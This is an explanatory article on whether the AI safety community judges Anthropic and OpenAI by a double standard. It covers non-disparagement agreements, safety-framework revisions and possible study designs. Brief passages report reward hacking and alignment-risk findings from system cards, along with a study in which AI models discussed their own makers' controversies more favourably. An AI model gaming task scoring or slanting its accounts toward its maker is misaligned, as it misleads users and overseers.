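# Does the AI safety community hold Anthropic and OpenAI to the same standard?

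## What is the charge, and who is involved?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Leaders of both companies have warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, and both say they are building it so that it turns out well.

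The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, forum writers, advocacy groups, evaluators and funders who work on severe risks from AI. Some members accuse others of excusing in Anthropic what they would condemn in OpenAI. Other members reply that Anthropic has earned gentler treatment, and some think people now judge Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI.

### The two companies

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and announced $1 billion in pledges from donors. It later changed its legal form to raise more money. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. This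 type of company must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's board and held 26% of its shares at the time of the change.

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, became its vice president of research and helped lead work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left in December 2020 and appeared to be on good terms with the company. OpenAI (2020) said that Amodei and a few colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research, and Altman wished them well. Amodei told coworkers that everyone shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly any intellectual task a person can.

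Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) gives the public explanation, that Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model. In private, the two sides had been fighting for years. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of both companies for an account that To Vima republished in March 2026. They agree that worries about safety drove the founders out, but they also describe a struggle over power and credit. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project, complained that Altman played down his contributions, and eventually would stay only if he could report directly to the board. In a memo from his last weeks, he contrasted companies that try to improve the world by selling products with companies that do safety research and deal with AI's dangers. He wrote that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.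 Soon afterwards he, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen others left.

The departure is stronger evidence of the group's priorities if its members gave up senior jobs purely over safety than if they also left over who was in charge. Within days of the news, at least one commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that the exits made OpenAI look worse for the world's chances with AI. So some of the sympathy for the new group came before Anthropic had done anything.

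Anthropic introduced itself in May 2021 as "an AI safety and research company" with $124 million from investors (Anthropic, 2021), and Amodei said it expected to focus on research in the near term. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the investment round, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. Both also fund AI safety work. Five years later, Anthropic was OpenAI's direct commercial rival. Hagey and Jin reported in To Vima that investors valued each company at more than $300 billion and that both were heading toward stock market listings.

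In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic still calls itself a "safety-first company" and says it hopes to start a "race to the top" in which developers compete to be the most secure and trustworthy. It too is a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say in choosing its directors. Its founders argue that a company so worried about AI should still build and sell it. They believe Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

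Nearly every dispute about Anthropic is ultimately about that argument. Readers who accept it will see a powerful new Claude model as part of the safety plan, and those who don't will see Anthropic running the same race as OpenAI with a better excuse. Anthropic also compares itself with its rivals. Hagey and Jin report that its internal brand strategy presents it as the "healthy alternative" to them, and that Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff.

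### Safety frameworks and system cards

Many of the complaints about both companies concern two kinds of document that the companies write themselves.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its AI models for and what safeguards those abilities trigger. The nonprofit METR, which tests models for such abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund at the research centre GovAI, counts eleven companies that had followed Anthropic's example by March 2026.

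In a typical frontier AI safety policy, the company describes an ability that would be dangerous, tests its models for it, and promises stronger protection against misuse and theft once a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed at the time. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies did both.

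The two companies' thresholds for biological weapons were also similar. Anthropic's applied to a model that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon. OpenAI's "High" threshold applied to a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model at that level needs safeguards before release, and one at the higher "Critical" level also needs them during development. The texts are similar enough that an outsider can reasonably compare what people said when each company loosened or stretched its own rules.

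The companies can and do rewrite these policies whenever they like. Anthropic lists eight versions of the RSP up to May 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. For a long time, only outside pressure held the companies to their frameworks, which is one reason it matters whether critics press both equally hard. California's SB 53 has since added some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

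A system card is the document a company publishes with a new model to report its safety tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic (2025) covered the tests its RSP called for, the models' behaviour when users tried to break the rules, and "reward hacking", in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. The findings can be unflattering, as in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, where Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk, roughly the danger that it acts against its makers' intentions, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

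Companies use the label loosely, though. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 card covered a product made of several models and a router that chose between them, and that its tests concentrated on some of those parts. Anthropic's cards cover a model's abilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. Thin cards from the two companies may therefore leave out different things. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

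### Whose responses count

The charge circulates mostly on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. LessWrong hosts long arguments about reasoning and AI risk. The Effective Altruism Forum serves the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and took AI's dangers seriously early on. Anthropic employees post there alongside people who want the company shut down. A post on either site is stronger evidence of its writer's views than of anyone else's.

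Watchdogs are outside groups that track or grade the companies' conduct. The Midas Project tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, and the Future of Life Institute grades them in its AI Safety Index. Such work often depends on close reading. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts a dispute in which OpenAI said in its defense that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler each read the passage and found it clear.

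Evaluators test the systems themselves, and for that they need the companies' cooperation. METR, the most prominent, is in the odd position of helping outsiders compare a kind of policy that it proposed. METR's *Published company policies* is a public index of these policies, with a notice that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Exercises like that are valuable here because the evaluator asks Anthropic and OpenAI the same questions.

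Advocacy groups try to change laws and public opinion. The Center for AI Safety is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Altman and Amodei both signed. Encode campaigns for AI legislation and was one of three sponsors of SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, so a group like Encode may have worked on the same side as a company whose conduct it also has to judge.

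People in the AI safety community often disagree with each other, and some change their minds. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Williams and Freund reacted badly at first but more favourably after a closer look. A critic could quote either reaction as the community's view.

Testing the claim that the community was silent about Anthropic therefore means finding particular people who criticised OpenAI for something and checking what they said when Anthropic did the same. In some cases the claim is false. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, closed a shared office for safety researchers in 2023, citing his doubts about Anthropic as one reason. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes him as "quite worried" about Anthropic's plan, which he summed up as "we are the good guys". As he saw it, the company would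 do a great deal of work on making AI more powerful so that it would have influence once AI became dangerous.

### The charge and the opposite complaint

In early 2025 a college student wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Anthropic had the best coding model, was pushing the technology forward and openly aimed to build AGI. Almost everyone in the movement would agree that the company might contribute to a catastrophe, the student wrote, "so why do they get a pass?" The student suggested that safety advocates might hope to work at Anthropic one day, and suspected that they might depend on funders with ties to it.

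One person replied that there was no such thing as "an EA perspective" on the question, and argued that safety research needs contact with the most advanced models. Another thought that many people did expect Anthropic to be less likely than its rivals to cause a disaster, and added that the movement might find it hard to turn against the labs after sending so many people to their safety teams. A third argued that faster progress would save lives now, which made Anthropic's mixture of speed and caution look good. Another reply listed prominent figures who were already hostile to the company, or to the movement for supporting it.

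The student's complaint was also broader than a double standard. In the post, the student objected that the movement was too friendly to AI companies in general, with Anthropic as the most puzzling case, and hardly mentioned OpenAI. Someone who goes easy on both companies may be too lenient but still holds them to the same standard.

A much longer post on the same forum, later in 2025, argued in detail that Anthropic's leaders had acted from the start as "moderate accelerationists", people who speed AI up while offering safety as the reason. Before Anthropic existed, Amodei's team at OpenAI scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of Anthropic's future founders published the research on "scaling laws", which showed how predictably models improve with more data and computing power. The post claims that this work showed competitors how to do the same and brought a product like ChatGPT forward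 by at least a few years. It also criticizes Anthropic for competing on how capable its models were, lobbying to soften safety legislation and selling to the US military.

The post also suggests that the community keeps being lenient because it trusts founders for years, until the evidence against them becomes too strong to ignore. By its account, safety-minded people backed DeepMind, lost faith in it and supported OpenAI, then lost faith in OpenAI and supported Anthropic.

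Some of the post's claims are better supported than others. The founders' role in GPT-3 is a matter of record. The claim about lost years rests on a guess about what other companies would otherwise have done, and the author admits that the post is not a balanced analysis. The author says that Anthropic's military work met less public backlash than OpenAI's, but doesn't tally the reactions to either. The author also concedes that Anthropic has "definitely been less reckless" in releasing models, but argues that it has still been reckless. The post judges Anthropic by its founding promise to put safety first, and a company can break that promise while behaving better than OpenAI.

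The opposite complaint also comes from a writer who opposes building superhuman AI. He said on his personal website that he had been "too critical of Anthropic specifically" and called this a mistake. He now tells people who insist on making AI more powerful to do it at Anthropic or, as his second choice, Google DeepMind, because he thinks both have a better safety culture. He also believed, though he wasn't certain, that OpenAI had no safety team, which is hard to reconcile with the tests and safeguards in its Preparedness Framework.

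His other reason, which does not depend on that comparison, is that attacking AI executives for building what they say is dangerous punishes candour, since they can avoid the attacks by no longer admitting the danger. Amodei has publicly put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at around 25% and builds it anyway, and the writer used to attack him for the inconsistency. If the writer is right, critics may be harshest on the company that is most open with them.

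Any difference in how the community treats the two companies could have three explanations. The first is bias, meaning that people go easier on Anthropic than its conduct deserves because of friendship, money or the hope of a job. The second is that Anthropic has the better record, so milder criticism of it is accurate. The third is that Anthropic has made larger promises, so people may trust it more in advance and then judge it more harshly when it falls short.

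## What evidence would show a double standard?

People hold Anthropic and OpenAI to a double standard if they respond differently to the two companies' actions in ways that relevant differences between the actions or the companies don't explain. For example, someone who is harsher on one company because it has broken more promises may be applying the same standard to both, but someone who is harsher on it because fewer of their friends work there is applying a double standard.

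### Four explanations and what they predict

Bias, a better record or larger promises could explain a gap in how people treat Anthropic and OpenAI. Fame could too, because more people know and write about OpenAI.

If people apply a double standard in Anthropic's favour, a bad act should lower their opinion of Anthropic less than an equally bad act lowers their opinion of OpenAI, even when they know the same facts about both. They may also accept excuses from Anthropic, such as the need to keep up with competitors, that they reject from OpenAI.

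If Anthropic simply has a better record, people should think better of it than of OpenAI both before and after a similar lapse, but the lapse should count equally against both companies. Each new lapse should also reduce the trust that Anthropic's record earned, so people should eventually stop excusing it.

If critics held Anthropic to a stricter standard, they would attack it for things they let pass at OpenAI. Broken promises are harder to judge, because a company that promised more can fail more often even if critics ask only that each company keep its word. Criticism of a broken promise shows a double standard only if the same critics would have forgiven OpenAI for breaking the same promise.

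If the only difference is that OpenAI gets more attention, we should see more posts of every kind about it, including praise, but critical posts about the two companies should be equally harsh on average. More attention also uncovers more faults, so the company that draws more investigators will probably end up with the worse known record even if both behave identically. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that two watchdogs published "The OpenAI Files" in June 2025, a collection of legal documents, press reports and insider accounts about the company's governance, leadership and safety culture. The collection could mean that OpenAI has more to hide, or that the watchdogs chose to investigate it.

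### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to tell leniency from a fair response. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that OpenAI is careless about safety and a 30% chance that Anthropic is. Both companies then weaken the same safeguard, which the observer thinks a careless company is twice as likely to do as a careful one.

To update each estimate, the observer converts the chance to odds, doubles the odds and converts the result back to a chance. For OpenAI, 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Doubling that gives 3, which is 75%. For Anthropic, 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Doubling that gives 0.86, which is 46%. The observer has applied the same standard to the same act by both companies, but now thinks that OpenAI is probably careless and that Anthropic probably isn't.

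Suppose the observer treats Anthropic's act as only 1.2 times as likely from a careless company as from a careful one. The chance that Anthropic is careless then rises from 30% to 34%, instead of to 46%. Anthropic's good record can't justify using 1.2, because the observer already counted the record in the 30%. The observer is being lenient unless the acts themselves differ, for example because Anthropic weakened its safeguard less, or gave public notice and reasons that a careless company would seldom bother to give.

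| Company and observer | Chance of carelessness before | How many times likelier the act is from a careless company | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 60% | 2 | 75% |
| Anthropic, same standard | 30% | 2 | 46% |
| Anthropic, lenient observer | 30% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Anthropic, harsh observer | 30% | 4 | 63% |

We should therefore compare the size of the update, which is best measured by the multiplier, or what statisticians call a likelihood ratio. Percentage points can mislead because they also depend on how sure the observer already was. With the same multiplier of two, the figure for OpenAI rises by 15 points and the figure for Anthropic by 16. If the observer had already been 95% sure that a company was careless, the same act would add only two or three points. A critic who was already nearly sure that OpenAI was careless may look unmoved by its latest lapse for that reason alone.

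Real people rarely publish their odds, and many probably write a critical post only when their distrust passes some level. An observer whose threshold is 50% would condemn OpenAI in this example and stay quiet about Anthropic. A second, similar lapse would raise the observer's distrust of Anthropic to 63%, and the observer would then condemn it too. Counting condemnations after one incident can therefore make a single standard look like two, and a run of incidents is more informative than one.

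The example also leaves out harm. Two companies might do the same thing equally carelessly, but one might cause more damage because more people use its product. It's reasonable to be angrier about the greater damage, so a fair comparison has to count it as a difference between the acts.

### Matched pairs and counts of posts

The easiest test is to compare reactions to two similar acts, one by each company. The researcher should choose such pairs before reading the reactions, since almost anyone could support either side by picking incidents afterwards. The researcher should also compare the same people's reactions to both acts, since a difference between two writers may just reflect their disagreement about AI companies.

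The order of the acts also matters. By the time the second company's conduct becomes public, readers have already argued about the practice once. They may be tired of the subject, or they may be angrier because the company saw the first scandal and had time to disclose its own conduct. A single pair can't separate these effects, so a good set would include some pairs in which Anthropic acted first.

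Researchers could also do a larger count, recording how many critical posts followed each incident, how quickly the first ones appeared and what the writers demanded. Raw totals would mostly reflect how famous each company is, so researchers would need to divide the number of critical posts by the number of all posts about that company. Demands may be the most useful measure, because a writer can make a mild or severe demand of a company of any size. Asking for an explanation is mild, while asking for a resignation or telling people not to work at the company is severe.

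Results also depend heavily on where researchers count posts. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) examines how Reddit users received 35 AI model releases. Among posts that mentioned only one company, 86.1% of those about Anthropic came from a forum for Claude users, and 85.8% of those about OpenAI came from a forum for ChatGPT users. Anthropic's models had a comparatively favourable reception, but this might just reflect who was posting, so the researchers compared opinions inside and outside the Claude forum. Anyone counting posts on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum would need a similar check, because Anthropic employees post there.

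That study is about the general public's opinion of products. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable count of how the safety community responded to the two companies' conduct.

### Swapping the company names

An experiment could compare reactions to the same act. Researchers would write one account of a company weakening a safeguard, put Anthropic's name in half the copies and OpenAI's in the other half, and ask each reader what should happen to the company. Each reader would see only one version, since anyone who saw both would guess the experiment's purpose.

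*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) applies this kind of careful rewriting to a different question. The researchers produced pairs of passages in which either an AI "crafts" content or people use the AI to produce it, and tried to keep the meaning and readability the same. Swapping company names takes less editing, but keeping the story plausible is harder, because people who follow AI closely know the real incidents and would notice if a story attributed an OpenAI policy to Anthropic.

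Fair readers can also use the company's name as evidence. In the worked example, a fair observer reaches 75% for OpenAI and 46% for Anthropic, so a fair group of readers would condemn the OpenAI version more often. Hiding the name wouldn't separate the effect of prejudice from that of the companies' records, because it would remove both. The experiment has to measure what readers thought before and after the story. Asking the same people twice might reveal its purpose, so a safer design would use two groups for each company, with only one of them reading the story before giving an opinion.

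The closest published experiment tested AI models. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about AI companies, using 25 prompt templates, one of which asked how the user should change their behaviour toward the company. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek tended to discuss their own makers' controversies more positively than those of other companies. The researchers registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

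That result isn't evidence about human critics, but a researcher could study them with a similar design. Because many models discussed the same stories, the comparison doesn't require every company's scandals to be equally serious. If one company's scandals were milder, models from all seven companies should have criticized it less. A researcher could ask regular LessWrong readers and people with no connection to AI, such as auditors or employment lawyers, to rate the same real incidents. If both groups rated Anthropic's incidents as milder, the incidents probably were milder. If only the LessWrong readers did, they might be lenient, or they might know relevant things about Anthropic that the other group doesn't.

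A name-swap experiment would also have to be large. Suppose 60% of readers condemn the OpenAI version and 50% condemn the Anthropic version. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Those two requirements fix the constant 7.85 in the standard formula, which gives

7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385 readers per group.

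Detecting a wider gap, 70% against 50%, would require only about 90 people per group, while detecting 55% against 50% would require nearly 1,600. The four-group design would require roughly 780 people per group, or over 3,000 in total, to detect a 10-point difference in how far the story shifts opinion of each company. Recruiting that many people who follow AI safety closely would be hard.

No published study appears to have run this experiment on human readers with Anthropic's and OpenAI's names. Claims of a double standard therefore rest on matched pairs, most of which people picked after seeing the reactions.

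### The trap in allowing for a company's record

Before attributing any remaining gap in treatment to bias, a researcher would want to account for each company's record. But much of what people call the record consists of the same community's earlier judgements.

Suppose an observer starts by giving both companies a 30% chance of being careless, and each company then commits the same four lapses. The observer doubles the odds that the company is careless for every OpenAI lapse but multiplies them by only 1.2 for every Anthropic lapse. After all four lapses, the observer puts the chance at 87% for OpenAI and 47% for Anthropic.

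The companies have behaved identically, and the verdicts on them differ only because of the observer's past leniency. A researcher who starts watching at each company's fifth lapse sees the observer double the odds for both. The researcher concludes that the observer is fair and that the verdicts differ because the companies' records do.

Ignoring the companies' records would also be a mistake, because every difference in treatment would then look like bias. The best approach is to rely on facts that don't depend on anyone's goodwill, such as what a contract said or whether a company published a promised document on time. Watchdog grades are more systematic than forum opinion, but the watchdogs are also part of the AI safety community.

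The record of lapses can be incomplete because people who saw them may have promised not to talk about them. It emerged in 2024 that both companies had asked departing employees to make such promises.

### The agreements with former employees

A person who signs a non-disparagement clause promises not to criticise a company. Shen (2024), an attorney who wants employers to stop using such clauses, wrote in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that they had been standard in separation agreements for years. Since ordinary companies use them too, a plain non-disparagement clause is weak evidence that an AI company is unusually careless or secretive.

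OpenAI's agreements went much further. On 17 May, Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that the company's exit papers forbade former employees from ever criticising it or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned as part of their pay. This equity was often worth millions of dollars. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he believed this would cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

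More documents came out the following week, showing that OpenAI had given some people seven days to sign. When one former employee refused and found a lawyer, the company changed its threat, telling him that people who didn't sign couldn't take part in future share sales. Since OpenAI wasn't on the stock market, those sales were the main way to turn equity into money.

Anthropic's agreements became public about six weeks after Piper's first report, when Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. He said he was confident of this from private information. He knew of no threat to vested equity but thought the effect on public discussion was "similarly bad".

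Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, which offer extra pay to people who leave, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, had decided that they conflicted with its mission, and had begun removing them on 1 June.

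| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Departing employees generally, perhaps more than 500 people | People who took severance, by default, and some employees outside the US; total unknown |
| Cost of refusing | Vested equity, or the chance to sell it | Severance pay |
| Secrecy | Signatories could not mention the agreement | The same, in at least some cases |
| How it came out | Press investigation with leaked documents | Forum post based on private information |
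| Relief offered | Release from the clause, unless it was mutual | Freedom to mention the agreement, and no enforcement over safety concerns |

The agreements differ most in what people stood to lose by refusing them. Someone who turned down Anthropic's terms gave up new money the company was offering, while someone who turned down OpenAI's stood to lose pay they had already earned. An employment lawyer who spoke to Vox called the threat to vested equity egregious and unusual, and one commenter on LessWrong noted that standard severance letters contain both non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. A fair observer should therefore judge OpenAI more harshly for its agreements than Anthropic.

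The two companies were much closer on secrecy. When signatories can't mention the agreement, outsiders may take their silence for contentment, whether the company offered severance or threatened to take equity. Each also kept its practice from the public until someone else exposed it. McCandlish's start date of 1 June fell two weeks after the first Vox report, and another commenter complained that Anthropic should have spoken up then instead of waiting for Habryka.

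#### What the companies said

Both companies' first explanations were later called into question. Sam Altman said that a provision about cancelling equity should never have been in OpenAI's documents, that the company had never used it and that he hadn't known about it. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* presents this statement alongside Piper's two reports. Days after Altman's statement, leaked documents showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers giving the company that kind of power over former employees' equity, according to Gizmodo.

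McCandlish wrote that Anthropic regretted that some agreements were "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a straightforward lie, because the agreement he knew about plainly forbade mentioning it. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, confirmed that his agreement was explicit about this. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic wasn't denying that it had offered confidential agreements, and that everyone was now free to talk about them.

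Readers had better grounds for doubting Altman than McCandlish, because Altman's signature was on the documents. Nobody produced similar evidence against McCandlish, and Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about the explicit clause. It's fair to treat a possible mistake more gently than a denial that documents contradict, provided people would give an OpenAI executive in McCandlish's position the same benefit of the doubt.

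OpenAI's remedy was more generous in one respect. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company told former employees on 23 May, six days after the first report, that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise it, unless it had made the same promise in return. McCandlish promised in his statement that Anthropic would not enforce its agreements against people with safety concerns. Nanda immediately asked whether it would still enforce them on other subjects. Anthropic later released him completely, but its position on everyone else remained unclear in that discussion.

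#### How people responded

The press paid far more attention to OpenAI. Vox investigated its agreements twice, and Bloomberg, CNBC and Gizmodo followed. The story was still in the news a year later, when Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked at Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), accused Altman in a court filing of lying to employees about what he knew of OpenAI's practices. News of Anthropic's agreements seems to have stayed mostly on forums and blogs.

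Unequal attention can explain much of that, even if no one in the safety community favours Anthropic. OpenAI had launched a talking version of ChatGPT four days before Piper's report, and two leaders of its safety work had resigned that week. Piper also had a much better story, about a researcher who had put a fortune at risk, and soon had documents to publish.

The community put much more organised effort into OpenAI's case than Anthropic's. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, listed over 500 former employees who might have signed non-disparagement agreements and invited them to say publicly if they were free to speak. Only five had reported being released. There seems to be no similar list for Anthropic, although several current and former employees volunteered in Habryka's discussion that they had signed no such agreement. OpenAI had apparently given its agreements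 to far more people, so a larger campaign made sense.

One reply to the list gives a reason not to treat silence as approval. It came from a former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR and had signed the agreement, but doubted that it had affected their choices much. They thought other things did more to discourage researchers from criticising AI companies: confidentiality rules, the companies' power to be less helpful in future, and the wish to look like neutral experts. Those pressures also apply at Anthropic, and would remain even if every non-disparagement clause were removed.

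The most severe demand about OpenAI came on 3 July 2024, within days of Habryka's disclosure. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) asked 80,000 Hours, a well-known careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, to stop advertising OpenAI jobs. Raemon thought it shouldn't advertise Anthropic jobs either, but found the case for that "somewhat less clear". The head of the job board replied that the board had already limited its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety roles after the recent news.

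The agreements were only one of Raemon's four main reasons, so they may not fully explain this apparently large difference in treatment. The others were that OpenAI hadn't delivered the computing power it promised to a safety team, that Altman had misled the board, and that several former employees doubted the company's safety culture. Raemon may have held both companies' agreements equally against them and still reached different conclusions about where people should work. The post doesn't show how much weight the agreements had.

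Some people in Habryka's discussion made the comparison sensibly. While little was known about Anthropic's agreements, one commenter listed questions based on what had made OpenAI's so bad: how much money was at stake, whether the company threatened to take something people already owned, whether those people had time to consult a lawyer, and whether the company fixed the whole problem once it became public. Settling the questions before most of the answers were known left less room to bend them in Anthropic's favour. Another commenter wondered how much perfection to demand from Anthropic given what was at stake, which could be the start of a stricter standard.

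Zvi Mowshowitz's posts offer the best comparison because he wrote about both cases. In May he found it highly implausible that OpenAI's executives hadn't known about the threats. He demanded that the company release all current and former employees unconditionally, let them acknowledge their agreements and guarantee in writing that they could sell their shares. He was still covering the fallout in June, in *OpenAI #8*, at least his third long post on it. In the same period he reported that a specialist in employment agreements would be surprised if Anthropic didn't use non-disparagement clauses too.

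When the Anthropic news broke, Mowshowitz covered it in a short section of his weekly roundup, *AI #72*. He quoted McCandlish's statement and Nanda's question, and said the agreements were not as bad as OpenAI's but similar in important ways. He thought it was reasonably normal to ask people to sign such terms in return for severance, as long as they could disclose the agreement and the company made an exception for safety. He worried that Anthropic might define "safety" narrowly, but he made no demands and left readers to decide how worrying the situation was.

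Much of that difference is fair. OpenAI had threatened people's savings, and Mowshowitz's posts about it also covered resignations and other broken promises. Anthropic had also said by then that people could disclose their agreements, which met his first condition. Its earlier position had not met it, because Nanda's agreement had forbidden him to mention that the agreement existed, the same secrecy Mowshowitz had told OpenAI to end. Mowshowitz also didn't ask Anthropic for the unconditional release he had demanded from OpenAI, although Anthropic had publicly offered less. On those two points he was probably more lenient with Anthropic than the difference in the contracts justifies. Habryka was not too lenient. He acknowledged that Anthropic hadn't threatened anyone's equity, but he kept pressing the company about the secrecy and accused its co-founder of lying.

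## How were weakened safety frameworks received?

Safety frameworks are public, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new, whereas outsiders learned about the secret agreements through leaks and private tips. Both companies loosened their frameworks in spring 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, but it isn't clear that this weakened it.

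### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI issued its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the company would not release a model that still posed a high risk with safeguards in place, and would stop training one that still posed a critical risk.

OpenAI replaced this framework with a second version on 15 April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to release a model at the High threshold once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

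OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring instead. It dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. It had promised independent audits of its results, but would now bring in outsiders only when it thought a release warranted it. OpenAI presented these changes as an improvement, promising "stronger requirements" for safeguards in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

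One new clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Critics focused on this clause, but Anthropic already had a similar one. Its first RSP allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic broadened the exception in the policy's second version, from October 2024.

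| | OpenAI's clause (April 2025) | Anthropic's clause (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI confirms that a competitor has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | A competitor passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards |
| Limit on extra risk | No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm | Anthropic would add only a small amount of risk |
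| Public statement | OpenAI announces that it is lowering its safeguards | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk from AI, including its own |
| Further condition | OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor and shares evidence of this | Anthropic invests heavily in making the case for US regulation |

OpenAI's clause is stricter in most respects. Anthropic's clause let the company act before a competitor had passed a threshold, and didn't require it to remain more careful than that competitor. The objection that OpenAI's clause invites a race to the bottom therefore applies to Anthropic's too.

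### What Anthropic changed before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. In September 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It applied ASL-3 protections to the model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons.

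That day the journalist Garrison Lovely, in his newsletter Obsolete, accused Anthropic of abandoning its promise, since the latest RSP did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, saying that the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

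Lovely updated the article after publication to explain that Anthropic's page of policy versions linked to a marked-up PDF that discussed the dropped promise, though the main list on that page didn't flag it. He also added another reply from Anthropic, which said the current RSP did define the abilities that would call for ASL-4. Lovely stood by the accusation because the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was nearing the next level, and the current policy didn't include them.

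Those additions make the charge much weaker than the headline, which said Anthropic had released a risky model without meeting its own earlier requirements. Anthropic had changed the promise seven months before the release and recorded the change where a determined reader could find it. One commenter also asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it was using the ASL-3 protections as a precaution and hadn't determined that Opus 4 needed them.

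Anthropic had also revised its RSP in October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a response to that revision, accepted that exact safeguards were hard to specify in advance. Its main objection was that important decisions now depended on little more than the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy.

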